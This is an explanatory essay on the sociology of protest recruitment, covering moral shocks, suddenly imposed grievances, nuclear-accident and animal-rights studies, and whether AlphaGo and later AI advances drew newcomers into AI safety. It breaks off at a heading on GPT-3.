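# Did AI breakthroughs recruit strangers to AI safety? Moral shocks and suddenly imposed grievances

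## What moral shocks and suddenly imposed grievances are

In the sociology of protest, a moral shock is an event or piece of information that offends people's sense of how things should be so strongly that they are inclined to act, whether or not they have ties to activists. The American sociologist James Jasper coined the term in the 1990s. A suddenly imposed grievance is a harm or threat that arrives abruptly, from outside and in public view, unlike a discontent people have lived with for years. The sociologist Edward Walsh introduced the term in 1981 to describe what had happened around Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Both men wanted to know how an event can turn bystanders into activists.

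The same question arises about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing harm on a very large scale. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In 2020 the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent prose and could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that let anyone with a web browser use a similar model. Each of these was a capability jump, a public demonstration or release that showed AI doing much more than most observers expected at the time. A run of public warnings and incidents followed in 2026.

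*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good), uses the 1979 nuclear accident as a guide to how Americans might respond if AI visibly caused significant but not catastrophic damage. The post is mostly about public concern and regulation. Jasper's theory bears most directly on the narrower question of whether such events also bring in new people, particularly those who knew nobody in AI safety beforehand.

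### The puzzle

Until the 1960s most scholars explained protest by the feelings of the protesters, usually in unflattering terms. The French writer Gustave Le Bon thought crowds were impulsive and credulous. Later authors traced activism to alienation, or to unresolved trouble with one's father. Goodwin and Jasper (2006) write in *Emotions and Social Movements* that by the early 1970s many sociologists had taken part in the movements they studied, or sympathised with them, and the activists they saw were neither isolated nor deranged. So they looked at organisation, money and political openings instead, and largely stopped using grievances to explain protest. Two of these scholars, Craig Jenkins and Charles Perrow, called grievances "relatively constant and pervasive", which would mean they can't explain why protest breaks out in one year and not in another.

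This school became known as resource mobilisation theory. Its best-known statement is McCarthy and Zald's *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977). They were willing to assume that any society always contains enough discontent to supply a movement's rank and file, provided that the movement is effectively organised and can draw on the resources of some established elite. They took the wording from the earlier theorists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, who had called the assumption extreme. For some purposes, McCarthy and Zald went further and allowed that organisers can define, create and manipulate discontent.

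Their example was Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly. Older people joined groups to lobby for it only after the bill was before Congress, and a lobbying group set up by the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, organised them. The elderly had long needed money for medical care, but that need alone had not been enough to get them organised.

The other half of the case against grievances came from studies of who joins. *Social Movements*, a 1988 review chapter by McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, gathered the results. Eight of the nine studies compared in an earlier survey identified prior personal contact as the richest source of recruits. Among 330 members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement in the United States, 82 per cent had joined through existing ties to members. The sharpest comparison comes from Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that took volunteers to Mississippi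 to support black civil rights, because some applicants withdrew before it began. Those who went and those who withdrew supported the project's aims equally strongly, but twice as many of those who went had strong ties to other volunteers.

The finding has held up. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Stefaan Walgrave treats it as settled that people are far more likely to join a cause when someone they know asks them to.

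All this left two things unexplained. The first, which Walsh's idea addresses, is why protest sometimes surges after an accident or a court ruling among people whose organisations and friendships have not changed. The second, which Jasper's idea addresses, is why some people join a movement without knowing anyone in it. If 82 per cent of a movement's members came through ties, 18 per cent came some other way.

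### Walsh: a grievance that arrives all at once

Walsh argued that grievances are not always constant, and that some begin at a particular time. McAdam and colleagues summarise suddenly imposed grievances as dramatic, highly publicised and often unexpected events, such as man-made disasters, major court decisions and acts of official violence, that make more people aware of a grievance and opposed to it. Their examples include the protests near Three Mile Island, the resistance in Boston in the 1970s to court-ordered busing (sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to mix the races), and the protests in Santa Barbara, California, after a large oil spill. They also suggest reading the Vietnam War as a series of such grievances, with each new draft quota or bombing campaign adding to the opposition.

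In that summary, a suddenly imposed grievance may lead more people to act on dispositions they already have, and it need not convert anyone. For example, a Harrisburg resident who had vaguely disliked the reactor down the river now has a reason to go to a meeting about it.

Walsh brought grievances back into the explanation of protest but kept organisation in it. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, a 1995 comparison of anti-nuclear movements in Western Europe, note that his analysis goes beyond a pure grievance model because it also considers how far people around Harrisburg had mobilised before the accident. Cable, Walsh and Warland returned to the area for *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (1988) and found that some people came to protest through shared grievances and others through friends. Jasper made the bolder claim about people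 with no ties at all.

### Jasper: how a shock is supposed to work

Jasper developed the idea with Jane Poulsen in a 1995 article, "Recruiting Strangers and Friends", and then in his book *The Art of Moral Protest* (1997). Wrenn describes her own moral shock in *A Month of Vegan Research* (2013). She grew up in a rural Appalachian town where nobody she knew cared about animal rights. At 13, she was watching a cooking show with her mother when the host walked into a butcher's shop where pigs' heads hung from the ceiling. She became a vegetarian immediately.

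The sequence starts with an event or a piece of information. It can be public, like a court ruling, or as small as a scene in a cooking show, and it can shock people even if nobody intended it to.

The event then breaches an expectation, which can be a forecast, such as expecting rain, or a standard, such as expecting honesty from a bank. A moral shock has to violate a standard, and the cases that best fit Jasper's account also break a forecast, as any surprise does. *Moral Shock*, a philosophical paper, describes the experience as intense bewilderment at events that disrupt our sense of "what the world should be like and how people should behave". By that description, a person could see an outrage coming for years and still be bewildered when it came. A machine that wins a board game ten years early breaks a forecast, but showing that it has wronged anyone takes a further argument.

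The next element is emotion, by which Jasper means a bodily feeling. Goodwin and Jasper compare it to vertigo or nausea. They also warn that sudden change can arouse not only anger, which can mobilise people, but also dread, which can paralyse them.

Then the person needs someone to blame. People who borrow the idea most often leave out this step, yet activists put much of their work into it, trying to turn a raw reaction into indignation at a particular company, court or minister. Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, summarises research, including Jasper's, which holds that activists have to define the harm in a threat and convincingly assign blame for it before people mobilise. The steps don't always happen in this order. In experiments by William Gamson and his collaborators, which Goodwin and Jasper describe, ordinary people who watched an authority figure break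 the rules became hostile before they had any worked-out account of the injustice. Gamson also saw a danger in the need for a target. Because angry people look for something concrete to blame, organisers may be tempted to offer them a villain when the real cause is complicated.

The last step is action, though the definition includes only an inclination to act. A person who is inclined to act still needs a way to get involved. Wrenn wrote to PETA, the animal rights organisation, which sent her literature with more shocking images, and she resolved to go vegan once she had left her parents' house. If she had had no organisation to write to, she might have done no more than change her diet.

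### How the two differ

A suddenly imposed grievance falls on particular people. Residents near a damaged reactor, for example, have reason to fear for themselves, so their protest is at least partly self-defence. A moral shock can move people whom the event does not directly affect. Goodwin and Jasper cite Kristin Luker's research on American opponents of abortion, in which *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that established a right to abortion, shocked certain women, mainly Catholic housewives, into lives of activism. The ruling took nothing from these women but offended their idea of what a court could permit.

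The same accident may be a grievance to a family five miles away and a moral shock to a reader in Oregon. Sociologists haven't separated the two strictly: the list of McAdam and colleagues includes opposition to the Vietnam War, which surely drew many people whom no draft board would ever call. The distinction still matters for AI because it changes where to look for recruits. A capability jump that works as a grievance should draw the people it threatens, such as translators or illustrators who fear for their income, while one that works as a moral shock could draw anyone who finds it outrageous that a company would build such a thing.

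Jasper's claim concerns ties to activists, which are different from ties to victims, and a person may have many of one kind and none of the other. After the United States began covert operations in Central America in the 1980s, members of American churches were especially quick to protest. Goodwin and Jasper report that Sharon Nepstad and Christian Smith explain this by the churchgoers' ties to the victims, which came from meeting missionaries and refugees.

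### What the claim about strangers says

A network tie here is a personal or organisational link that a recruit had, before joining, to someone already involved. A colleague or a shared student society counts. In the terms of Jasper and Poulsen's title, recruits with a tie are friends and those without one are strangers.

Drawing on surveys of animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters, Jasper and Poulsen argue that movements can recruit friends through existing ties but may need a moral shock to recruit strangers. This does not imply that every shock recruits strangers, or that any given shock recruits anyone. Koopmans and Duyvendak show that after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, anti-nuclear protest surged in West Germany but did not change in the neighboring Netherlands.

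Evidence that many strangers joined without any shock, for example out of idle curiosity or for a well-paid job, would therefore count against the claim. A shocking event that brings in nobody does not refute it.

Mediated recruits, who matter a great deal for AI safety, fall between friends and strangers. They came through a movement's own broadcasts (a podcast, blog, book, video or careers advice) rather than through a person. They have no network tie, so strictly they are strangers, but the movement reached them by its own effort, as McCarthy and Zald would expect of a well-resourced movement. A broadcast can also deliver a moral shock itself, since a "piece of information" qualifies as readily as an event. A reader horrified by a book about AI therefore supports Jasper's general theory but is not evidence that AlphaGo recruited anyone.

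Wrenn's history shows how easily a moral shock gets confused with an organisation's outreach. She says a cooking show drew her in, but a questionnaire that recorded only which organisation first sent her material would have listed PETA and missed the shock.

### Four checks

If AlphaGo, GPT-3, ChatGPT or the events of 2026 brought strangers into AI safety by shocking them, we should see four things.

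The most obvious check is timing. Recruits should rise soon after the event, and by more than the existing trend would have given. This is also the easiest check to pass for the wrong reasons. If donors put new money into AI safety in the same year, new jobs will fill whether or not anyone felt shocked. People also join in blocs through organisations they already belong to, because organisers find isolated individuals hard to reach and prefer to work through existing groups, so a jump in numbers may reflect one group's decision to take part. An event may also mobilise a movement's existing members, which makes a count of demonstrations a poor substitute for a count of newcomers. Goodwin and Jasper, for example, describe gay and lesbian activists in the United States who turned to militant protest after the Supreme Court upheld a sodomy law in 1986.

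The share of strangers among the recruits should also grow. A rise in numbers alone fits the older theory just as well, because an event can make it easier for people to persuade their friends. The comparison must be with the share before the event, and it must separate mediated recruits from people who joined without the influence of a friend or a podcast.

Recruits should name the event when they explain why they joined. This evidence is the closest to the experience that Jasper describes, but it is also the least reliable. People tidy their memories, and "I saw AlphaGo win and changed my life" makes a better story than "a friend kept sending me links". These accounts also come only from people who joined, not from the many who watched the same match and did nothing. Still, if hardly any strangers mention an event, even unprompted and years later, it is hard to argue that the event recruited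 them.

The remaining check follows from the step about blame. An event for which people hold no one responsible should recruit few of them, however startling it is. Grimm, Ahmed and Şakar (2025), in *The Challenges of Mobilizing after Emergency Events*, argue that many kinds of violent event can mobilise opposition if people can attribute responsibility to the authorities. Unlike the other three checks, this one can separate a moral shock from astonishment. If a release that most people greeted as a marvel brought in as many strangers as an incident with an obvious culprit, then something other than moral shock as Jasper defines it was recruiting them, perhaps curiosity or a sense of where the future lay.

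### Whom the events might have moved

"AI safety" covers at least three populations, and an event could easily move one of them and leave the others where they were.

The AI safety field consists of the people paid or trained to research or govern risks from advanced AI. Joining takes skills and usually a salary, so the number of posts limits how many people can join. Someone alarmed by AlphaGo in 2016 might not have appeared on any staff list until years later. Of the three populations, this is the one resource mobilisation theory should explain best, and the one for which the timing check is weakest.

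The AI protest movement consists of groups that use petitions, volunteer lobbying and demonstrations to slow or stop advanced AI. One example is PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. A person can join such a group in an afternoon. These groups are also much closer to what Walsh and Jasper studied, and they name opponents, which the theory requires and research institutes often avoid.

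The general public is everyone else, and its response can be seen in opinion polls and news coverage. But many people whose opinions change never join a movement. McAdam and colleagues report a Dutch study in which Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed 114 people before and after a major peace demonstration. About a quarter rejected the demonstration's goals, which left nearly three-quarters as possible participants, but only four per cent went.

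## Studies of nuclear accidents and animal rights protest

Sociologists have tested these ideas mainly on activism over nuclear power and the treatment of animals. The studies are few, most are decades old, and later writers often overstate their findings when citing them.

### Protesters with no friends in the movement

Jasper and Poulsen surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters and compared their reasons for taking part. Fewer of the animal rights protesters cited family, friends or earlier activism in other causes. Moral shocks had often recruited them directly, whereas the anti-nuclear movement recruited more through existing networks. Jasper and Poulsen think the most effective shocks use a condensing symbol, an image or phrase that conveys a whole moral argument, such as a photograph of a caged animal.

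The comparison shows that friends mattered less in one movement than in the other, but they may have mattered a good deal in both. Later writers have interpreted the result in opposite ways. Wrenn (2012), in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, reports that animal rights activists were more likely to be recruited through shocks than through networks. Fernández, in *The Emotional Politics of Images*, quotes a sentence from the original article that identifies "previous contact with someone in the movement" as the most important factor in recruitment. That sentence is on the third page of a twenty-page article, so it probably summarizes earlier research rather than the survey.

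Jasper and Poulsen describe the shocks as visual and verbal rhetoric, meaning the pictures and arguments that animal rights groups presented to the public. Many of these strangers were therefore mediated recruits. The anti-nuclear movement had a famous accident to point to, but it recruited through friends. The survey is decent evidence that a movement can recruit strangers by shocking them, but weak evidence that an event can recruit them without a movement's help.

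The study's sample is also limited to people who attended movement events. *On Movements*, a chapter by Tindall, Stoddart and colleagues on how to study activists' networks, groups the study with others that question people at protests and similar events. This method spares researchers from having to find a membership list, which organisations rarely like to share, but it leaves out anyone who saw the same photograph, felt just as sick and stayed at home.

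Animal rights groups may find more strangers because animals have no social networks through which to recruit people. Wrenn (2023), in *Shocked or Satiated?*, points out that the movements for civil rights, women's rights and gay rights could call on churches, relatives and classmates. Also, when a movement is young and small, few people can have a friend in it, so most of its recruits will be strangers whether or not anything shocked them.

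### Three Mile Island

Walsh studied an actual event, the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. More than 150,000 people left their homes near the plant, and all of them could return within a few weeks. According to Koopmans and Duyvendak, Walsh's 1981 article showed a strong rise in anti-nuclear activity around Harrisburg after the accident.

He did not think the accident alone had done this. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), on how citizens organise over radioactive waste, quotes his view that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available". Such an ideology was available by 1979. The Abalone Alliance had blockaded California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in 1977, when police arrested 47 people. PBS SoCal's *Across the Blue Line* recounts that in June 1979, three months after the accident, more than 40,000 people came to a rally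 against the same plant, on the other side of the country from Three Mile Island. The size of the crowd doesn't show how many of them were strangers to the movement and how many were brought by friends.

Walsh and Warland (1983), in *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*, examined how many of the people with a grievance acted on it. They drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that most people won't work for a shared goal if they will enjoy the result anyway, which makes them free riders. Walsh and Warland counted people as activists if they belonged to an organised group, and as free riders if they shared a group's aim but didn't join.

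By then the dispute was over whether the plant should reopen, and only five per cent of residents were undecided. Yet 87 per cent of those who opposed reopening and 98 per cent of those who favoured it took no part in any organised effort for their side.

The partial meltdown in Pennsylvania seems to have mobilised people nearby rather well by the low standards of protest. The figure there was thirteen per cent, whereas about one in twenty of the people who might have gone to the Dutch peace demonstration that Klandermans and Oegema studied actually went. The two figures measure different things, but joining a group usually takes more commitment than going on a march, which makes the Pennsylvania figure more impressive.

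Olson's prediction was more accurate than his explanation. Only about a quarter of the free riders stayed out for the self-interested reason he gave. Slightly more gave the most common reason, that they didn't know of any active group. These people lacked information about where to go, which a bigger shock would not have given them.

The activists also differed from their neighbours before the accident. They were more likely to be liberal, hold anti-nuclear views and follow politics, and they had more ties outside the affected communities. This suggests that the accident mostly mobilised people who were already somewhat inclined towards activism.

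That conclusion depends on what people said about their earlier selves, and an activist may wrongly remember having always distrusted the reactor. Passy (2001), in *Socialization, Connection, and the Structure/Agency Gap*, discusses how far to trust such memories. She cites Coen van Rij, who asked trade unionists on two occasions when they had joined. Only 46 per cent gave the same year both times, and another 25 per cent were a year out. When asked about their attitudes, 92 per cent gave consistent answers. Passy finds this reassuring, but it is less so for dates than for attitudes, because more than a quarter of the members gave joining years at least two years apart, which is enough to put their joining on the wrong side of an accident.

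Of the Three Mile Island studies, the one by Cable and colleagues bears most directly on strangers. They used a survey, newsletters and fieldwork to compare activists from four community organisations that had formed in response to the accident. In the two larger communities, many activists had protested before, and the groups recruited through existing friendships. In the other two, recruitment was less likely to follow established networks. People there formed what Cable and colleagues call utilitarian alliances, working together because they had the same problem.

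The same accident, in the same part of Pennsylvania, recruited people in both of the ways that sociologists had been arguing about. People joined through earlier ties to experienced protesters where there were such protesters, while the grievance mattered more where there were few. Two years after the accident, the groups still differed in their networks and ideology.

This is good evidence for Walsh, and about the best there is. But it covers only four groups, and "less likely" means that some people in the two smaller communities may still have brought a friend. These activists also lived near a damaged reactor, so their case shows that strangers will organise to protect themselves. It is harder to believe that strangers will organise over something happening to other people.

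### Chernobyl and the four countries

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, caught fire and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Koopmans and Duyvendak saw the accident as a test that Three Mile Island could not provide. If grievances drive protest, countries that suffer the same grievance at the same time should protest to a similar degree, whereas their levels of protest should differ if organisation or political openings drive it.

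They recorded the anti-nuclear protests reported between 1975 and 1989 in one national newspaper from each of West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Where organisers and police disagreed about the size of a crowd, they used the highest figure in the report. This inflates the totals, but it should do so similarly in every country.

The scale of protest differed widely between countries. In West Germany the number of protests rose sharply, ranging from mass demonstrations to the sabotage of electricity pylons. Switzerland had only a few more protests than before, but some were large. France had slightly more protests but no significant rise in attendance. In the Netherlands nothing changed, and the few rallies drew a few dozen people each. Germans in Saarbrücken demonstrated against the French nuclear station at Cattenom, which nobody in France challenged.

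Koopmans and Duyvendak explain this by what was already happening in each country. Germans were already fighting over a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before Chernobyl. They had an organised movement, a building site to march on and a large opposition party, the Social Democrats, that opposed the plant. The French movement had become marginal after the Socialists took office in 1981, and every major party still backed nuclear power. The Dutch movement had largely dissolved after failing to close the country's two reactors. A dispute over sites for two new ones might have revived it, but with an election coming, the government quickly postponed the decision.

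Besides timing and organisation, the argument concerns how people came to understand the accident. Nobody in Western Europe could see or feel the radiation, so people learned what had happened to them from officials and journalists. At Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, the authorities forbade children to play on the grass, and lettuces were left unharvested. Across the bridge, around Strasbourg, officials declared similar lettuces harmless. The West German government in Bonn also wanted to reassure the public, but it could not stop state and local authorities from closing playgrounds and banning fresh vegetables. In France the authorities maintained that the cloud had largely stopped at the border, and hardly anyone with a public platform contradicted them. On this view, politicians, scientists and activists had to establish what the fallout meant before it could become a grievance,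 and they had different means of doing so in each country.

To see whether the pattern held beyond one accident, Koopmans and Duyvendak compared public opinion in eight countries with how much of their 1974 nuclear programmes those countries had carried out by 1988. The margin in the table is the percentage of people who thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who thought it worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

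| Country | Anti-nuclear margin, 1978 | Anti-nuclear margin, 1987 | Share of 1974 plan realised by 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +12 | +6 | 132% |
| France | +2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | +10 | 84% |
| West Germany | +11 | +19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | +1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | +26 | +27 | 11% |
| Denmark | −3 | +49 | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 0% |

Opposition to nuclear power fell in the two countries that built all the plants they had planned, and it was strongest in the three that built few or none. Koopmans and Duyvendak infer that public opinion followed opponents' success in limiting construction, and that people stopped regarding nuclear power as a problem where they found they could do nothing about it.

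The Netherlands had a larger anti-nuclear majority than West Germany in both 1978 and 1987, yet protest there stayed at its usual low level after Chernobyl.

A defender of Walsh could reply that he never held the view that Chernobyl refutes, because he left room for prior organisation. He too would have expected the surge in West Germany, which had an experienced movement and an active campaign. Koopmans and Duyvendak also accept that German protest might have risen less without the accident, so the accident still had some effect.

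The defender could then question whether the four countries suffered the same grievance. Koopmans and Duyvendak cite figures showing that West Germany and Switzerland received moderate average doses of radiation in the first year, while France and the Netherlands received relatively small ones. More people also protested in the two countries with more fallout. Koopmans and Duyvendak answer that nobody knew the averages in the first weeks, that parts of France measured up to four hundred times the normal level, and that one of the big German demonstrations was at Brokdorf, in an area the fallout had barely touched. Their answer is reasonable, but four countries are too few to settle the matter.

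Official restrictions, such as those on lettuce, also created grievances. A mother in Kehl whose town had just closed the playground had a grievance that a mother in Strasbourg did not, regardless of their exposure to fallout. Hers could count as a suddenly imposed grievance in Walsh's sense, but officials did much of the imposing, which is close to Koopmans and Duyvendak's original argument.

Their inference about opinion is weaker than their account of the protests. They have only two readings of opinion, nine years apart, and the second comes after Chernobyl, so the table can't separate the slow effect of cancelled plants from the quick effect of the accident. Italy, for example, fits both their argument, because it abandoned nuclear power, and Walsh's, because it received one of the highest radiation doses in Western Europe.

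The Chernobyl study counts protests and participants but does not identify who took part, which is its main weakness on the question of strangers. The Germans who marched that summer may have been veterans of the Wackersdorf protests, friends of those veterans, or people who had never thought about reactors. The newspaper counts therefore can't show whether Jasper's claim is true in any of the four countries.

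### Networks and the people who do join

Differences between countries don't explain why one German marched and her neighbour didn't. Researchers who study networks answer that somebody asked her. David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson made the classic case for this view in a 1980 article, arguing that who joins a movement depends heavily on whom its members can reach. The Dutch peace study supports this view. According to Tindall and colleagues, the few who took part differed from the many who only sympathised in whether they had ties to other participants and whether those people had asked them to come.

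Doug McAdam, who studied the Freedom Summer volunteers, added that the importance of personal ties depends on what a movement asks people to do. He distinguished the costs of taking part, such as time and money, from the risks, such as injury or prison. Where either is high, friends provide moral support and sometimes bail. By that reasoning, a stranger should find it easier to sign a petition than to join a blockade, and a shock that increases signatures may not increase turnout at blockades.

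With Ronnelle Paulsen, McAdam later set out four conditions for joining. Someone has to make a specific attempt to recruit the person, the person has to see a link between taking part and who they are, the people who sustain that identity have to support the link, and nobody else who matters to the person can object strongly. A devout student who hears about a campaign from her chaplain may meet all four conditions, while a stranger who has just watched a horrifying film meets at most the second.

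Passy thinks most network studies show that social ties matter without showing what they do. She surveyed 646 randomly chosen members of the Bern Declaration, a Swiss organisation concerned with poor countries, and also collected life histories. The case is useful here because the organisation's members act on behalf of other people, as people recruited by a moral shock usually do. She argues that networks have three separate functions. They teach people to care about an issue, connect those who care to an organisation, and influence the final decision to take part, for instance by shaping a person's sense of whether taking part will do any good.

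A shock such as an image or an accident can make someone care about an issue in an afternoon, which otherwise takes years through personal networks. But it can't give that person a phone number to call or a friend who has been to a meeting and recommends it, so a stranger has to find those elsewhere.

The share of recruits who join without a personal contact varies between movements. Peace Magazine's *The B.C. Activist*, a survey of peace activists in British Columbia, found that 53 per cent of those who had become active in the previous two years first reached their group through a personal contact, compared with 82 per cent in Nichiren Shoshu. The activists most often said they had not joined sooner because they lacked information, had not realised how important the issue was, or felt powerless. Shocking news could inform people and convince them that the issue is important, but it could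 also make them feel more powerless.

Like Jasper and Poulsen's survey, most of the network studies covered only people who joined. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how many people had a friend in the movement but never got involved. McAdam and the Dutch researchers avoided this problem by questioning people both before and after the event. Both found that ties mattered, which is the main reason to believe the other network studies.

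### When shocking material fails

Moral shocks are of practical interest to animal advocates, who must decide what to put on their leaflets. In 2009 the legal scholar Elizabeth DeCoux argued that abolitionists, who want to end the use of animals and not merely reform it, were failing to win converts because they described too little suffering. Wrenn wrote her review partly in reply. Of the 12 abolitionist groups she looked at, half used hardly any graphic material and only one depended on it heavily, but she doubted that using more would help.

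Some of the research she collected supports the idea that moral shocks recruit people. In Barbara McDonald's study of vegans, information about cruelty had often prompted the switch. Some gave up animal products at once. Others put the information out of their minds until it came back to them later, and the process could take years. If that delay is typical, counting recruits in the months after a shock will miss some of them.

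The evidence on the other side starts with Marie Mika's focus groups, in which college students reacted very negatively to a set of PETA advertisements, especially those that offended deeply held beliefs or didn't seem credible. One advertisement likened the treatment of animals to the Holocaust. Mika mostly tested whether students dislike being provoked. As Wrenn notes, the study was a rather unfair test of graphic suffering, because only two of the advertisements showed suffering animals, and both had religious or other cultural overtones.

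Mika's more useful finding is that advertisements promoting vegetarianism drew the least interest. She thinks this is because they accuse the viewer. In her phrase, "the enemy is thyself". Jasper's theory depends on there being someone to blame, and it works badly when that person is the viewer. A campaign against laboratory tests is easier because the people who run the tests are few, work out of sight and are almost never the person reading the leaflet.

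People also fit what they see into beliefs they already hold. In 2011 an organisation called FARM paid passers-by a dollar each to watch a four-minute film that showed what happens to farmed animals and urged viewers to go vegan. When FARM contacted them a month later, a considerable share had pledged to eat fewer animal products and said that they had done so. Fewer went vegan. Gary Francione, the leading abolitionist theorist, had predicted this sort of result. He argued that people who see terrible treatment conclude that the treatment should improve, because they already believe that using animals is acceptable if it is done kindly. The film shocked some viewers into supporting a milder cause than its makers intended.

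Wrenn also reports the worry that audiences have seen too much. Her evidence is that the number of vegans in the United States stagnated, or even fell, while coverage of animal suffering increased. This argument is weak, because the total could also stay flat if shocks kept bringing people in while others gave up veganism.

Activists may give up partly because of the shocks. In email interviews with 25 new and established activists, Wrenn found that many avoided the movement's own graphic material to protect themselves from distress and exhaustion, although they still thought it useful for reaching outsiders. Faunalytics' *How Animal Advocates Approach Moral Shocks* warns that the sample was small and included people who followed Wrenn on Twitter, so the study shows that some activists avoid the material, but not how many.

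Wrenn cites Donna Maurer and Elizabeth Cherry, who both found that most vegans came to veganism through people they knew, while Jasper and Poulsen found that many animal rights protesters had joined as strangers. These findings seem to conflict, but becoming vegan and going to a protest are different acts, and someone who marches against a laboratory may still eat meat. Changing what one eats at every meal, in front of one's family, is the sort of demanding commitment for which McAdam would expect friends to matter most.

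### When strangers have joined

Shocks have worked on people who were already disposed to agree. Jasper came to accept this, and Fernández quotes him as writing in 2011 that shocks "do not change people's underlying values; they only clarify or activate them". The activists around Three Mile Island fit that description, and so do FARM's passers-by, who acted on a belief in kindness they already held.

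Strangers also needed to be able to find an organisation to join. Animal rights groups delivered the shock themselves, so they could print their address on the back of a leaflet with a photograph on the front. People shocked by a nuclear accident had to find a group on their own, and the Pennsylvania residents who had never heard of a local one stayed at home.

Protest grew more easily when somebody else was to blame and a decision was still open. Chernobyl was a Soviet failure, and West Germans could do nothing to the Soviet Union, but they could march on the unfinished nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf. The Dutch and Swiss governments seem to have understood this. Each postponed its most disputed nuclear project in 1986, which left protest that might have grown without a target.

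Strangers made up more of the recruits where there were few existing activists to bring their friends, as in animal rights and the two smaller communities near Three Mile Island. Those two communities are the only cases here in which researchers traced the recruitment of strangers to an event rather than to a movement's own pictures and leaflets, and the people who joined there lived near a damaged reactor.

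## AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT in the words of those they moved

Anyone shocked by AlphaGo, GPT-3 or ChatGPT was reacting to what the systems seemed to mean, because, unlike a failing reactor, they caused no damage on the day they appeared. Some of these people wrote about their reactions within days, others years later.

### A Go match in Seoul

In January 2016, DeepMind announced in a scientific journal that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to nil the previous October. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul that March, and *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) reported that the second game was streamed live on YouTube.

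Go has too many possible moves for a computer to search them the way chess programs do, and strong players rely heavily on intuition. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, guessed that at the rate of progress at the time, a program might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took only two years.

The match surprised Go professionals most. Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia wrote after the second game that the top players, including Lee, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory, and that Lee now called himself "nearly speechless". Forecasters had favoured AlphaGo. On the eve of the match, two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, both gave it about a 65 per cent chance of winning. People who followed AI research seem to have been surprised mostly in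 January, by a journal article that few others read. The grievances Walsh describes are both abrupt and public, but most of this group's surprise came before the public match.

One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had been warning about superhuman AI since the early 2000s and had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on the problem. On 27 January 2016 he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo's win against Fan Hui was at least ten years ahead of trend. He took the win as a sign that time was short, unlike earlier milestones such as the chess computer Deep Blue and robotic cars, because a fairly simple learning method had picked up something that human experts do by intuition. This suggested to him that human intelligence might be less complicated than people hoped.

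In March, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) drew lessons from the first games against Lee. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, not its margin of victory, so it seldom built the visible lead that a human player would want. Commentators thought several of its moves were mistakes until the game was lost. Yudkowsky saw this as a small, accidental illustration of what it would be like to oppose something smarter than oneself, since the loser may not know that anything is wrong until the end. He also noted that only five months separated the Fan Hui and Lee matches, and that a single company had leapt past everyone else. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note at the top saying that AlphaGo's loss had at least partly invalidated the essay.

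The essay is alarming in places, but it contains no complaint against DeepMind. Yudkowsky came closest to blaming anyone in the January post, where he criticized people who had looked at the problem in 2005 and decided that they needn't worry until 2050. He hoped, sarcastically, that they had enjoyed the resources they had saved. AlphaGo couldn't have recruited him, because he had been doing this work for more than a decade, but it did make him more worried.

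His recollections also show how hard it is to reconstruct past surprise from memory. Years later he recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance against Lee. When others looked up the 65 per cent figures, he replied that he had meant a narrower group. He may be right, but it took an argument to establish who had been surprised and when, even though he had bet his own money on the match.

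First-person accounts that date a change of career to AlphaGo are hard to find. People who were already interested followed the match more like sports fans. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a thread on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, one person was delighted to have walked into a room and asked who had been watching the big game. Another wondered whether MIRI had been wrong to bet against neural networks. Outside that circle, the Brown University computer scientist Littman (2016) wrote in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* that the victory was impressive but relatively narrow, which was a respectable view in March 2016.

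Go players had the most reason to see the match as a grievance, because their skill had just lost some of its standing. Scientific American collected reactions from the Go world in January. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, had been "really shocked" by the news that a computer would challenge Lee Sedol at all. Another contributor expected players to want a copy of the software so they could find the mistakes in their own games, which would be an unusual response from people with a grievance.

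Newcomers also had an established network to meet. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treats a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, fourteen months before the match, as a landmark. It led to an open letter for safe and beneficial AI that more than 8,000 people signed. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes the same meeting, whose host, the physicist Max Tegmark, had been advised to put Valium in the drinks in case of fist fights. By the end of that year, Elon Musk had pledged ten million dollars for safety research and academics were applying for it. Someone who entered the field in late 2016 could equally have been drawn by AlphaGo or by the grants.

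### GPT-3 and the people who copied it

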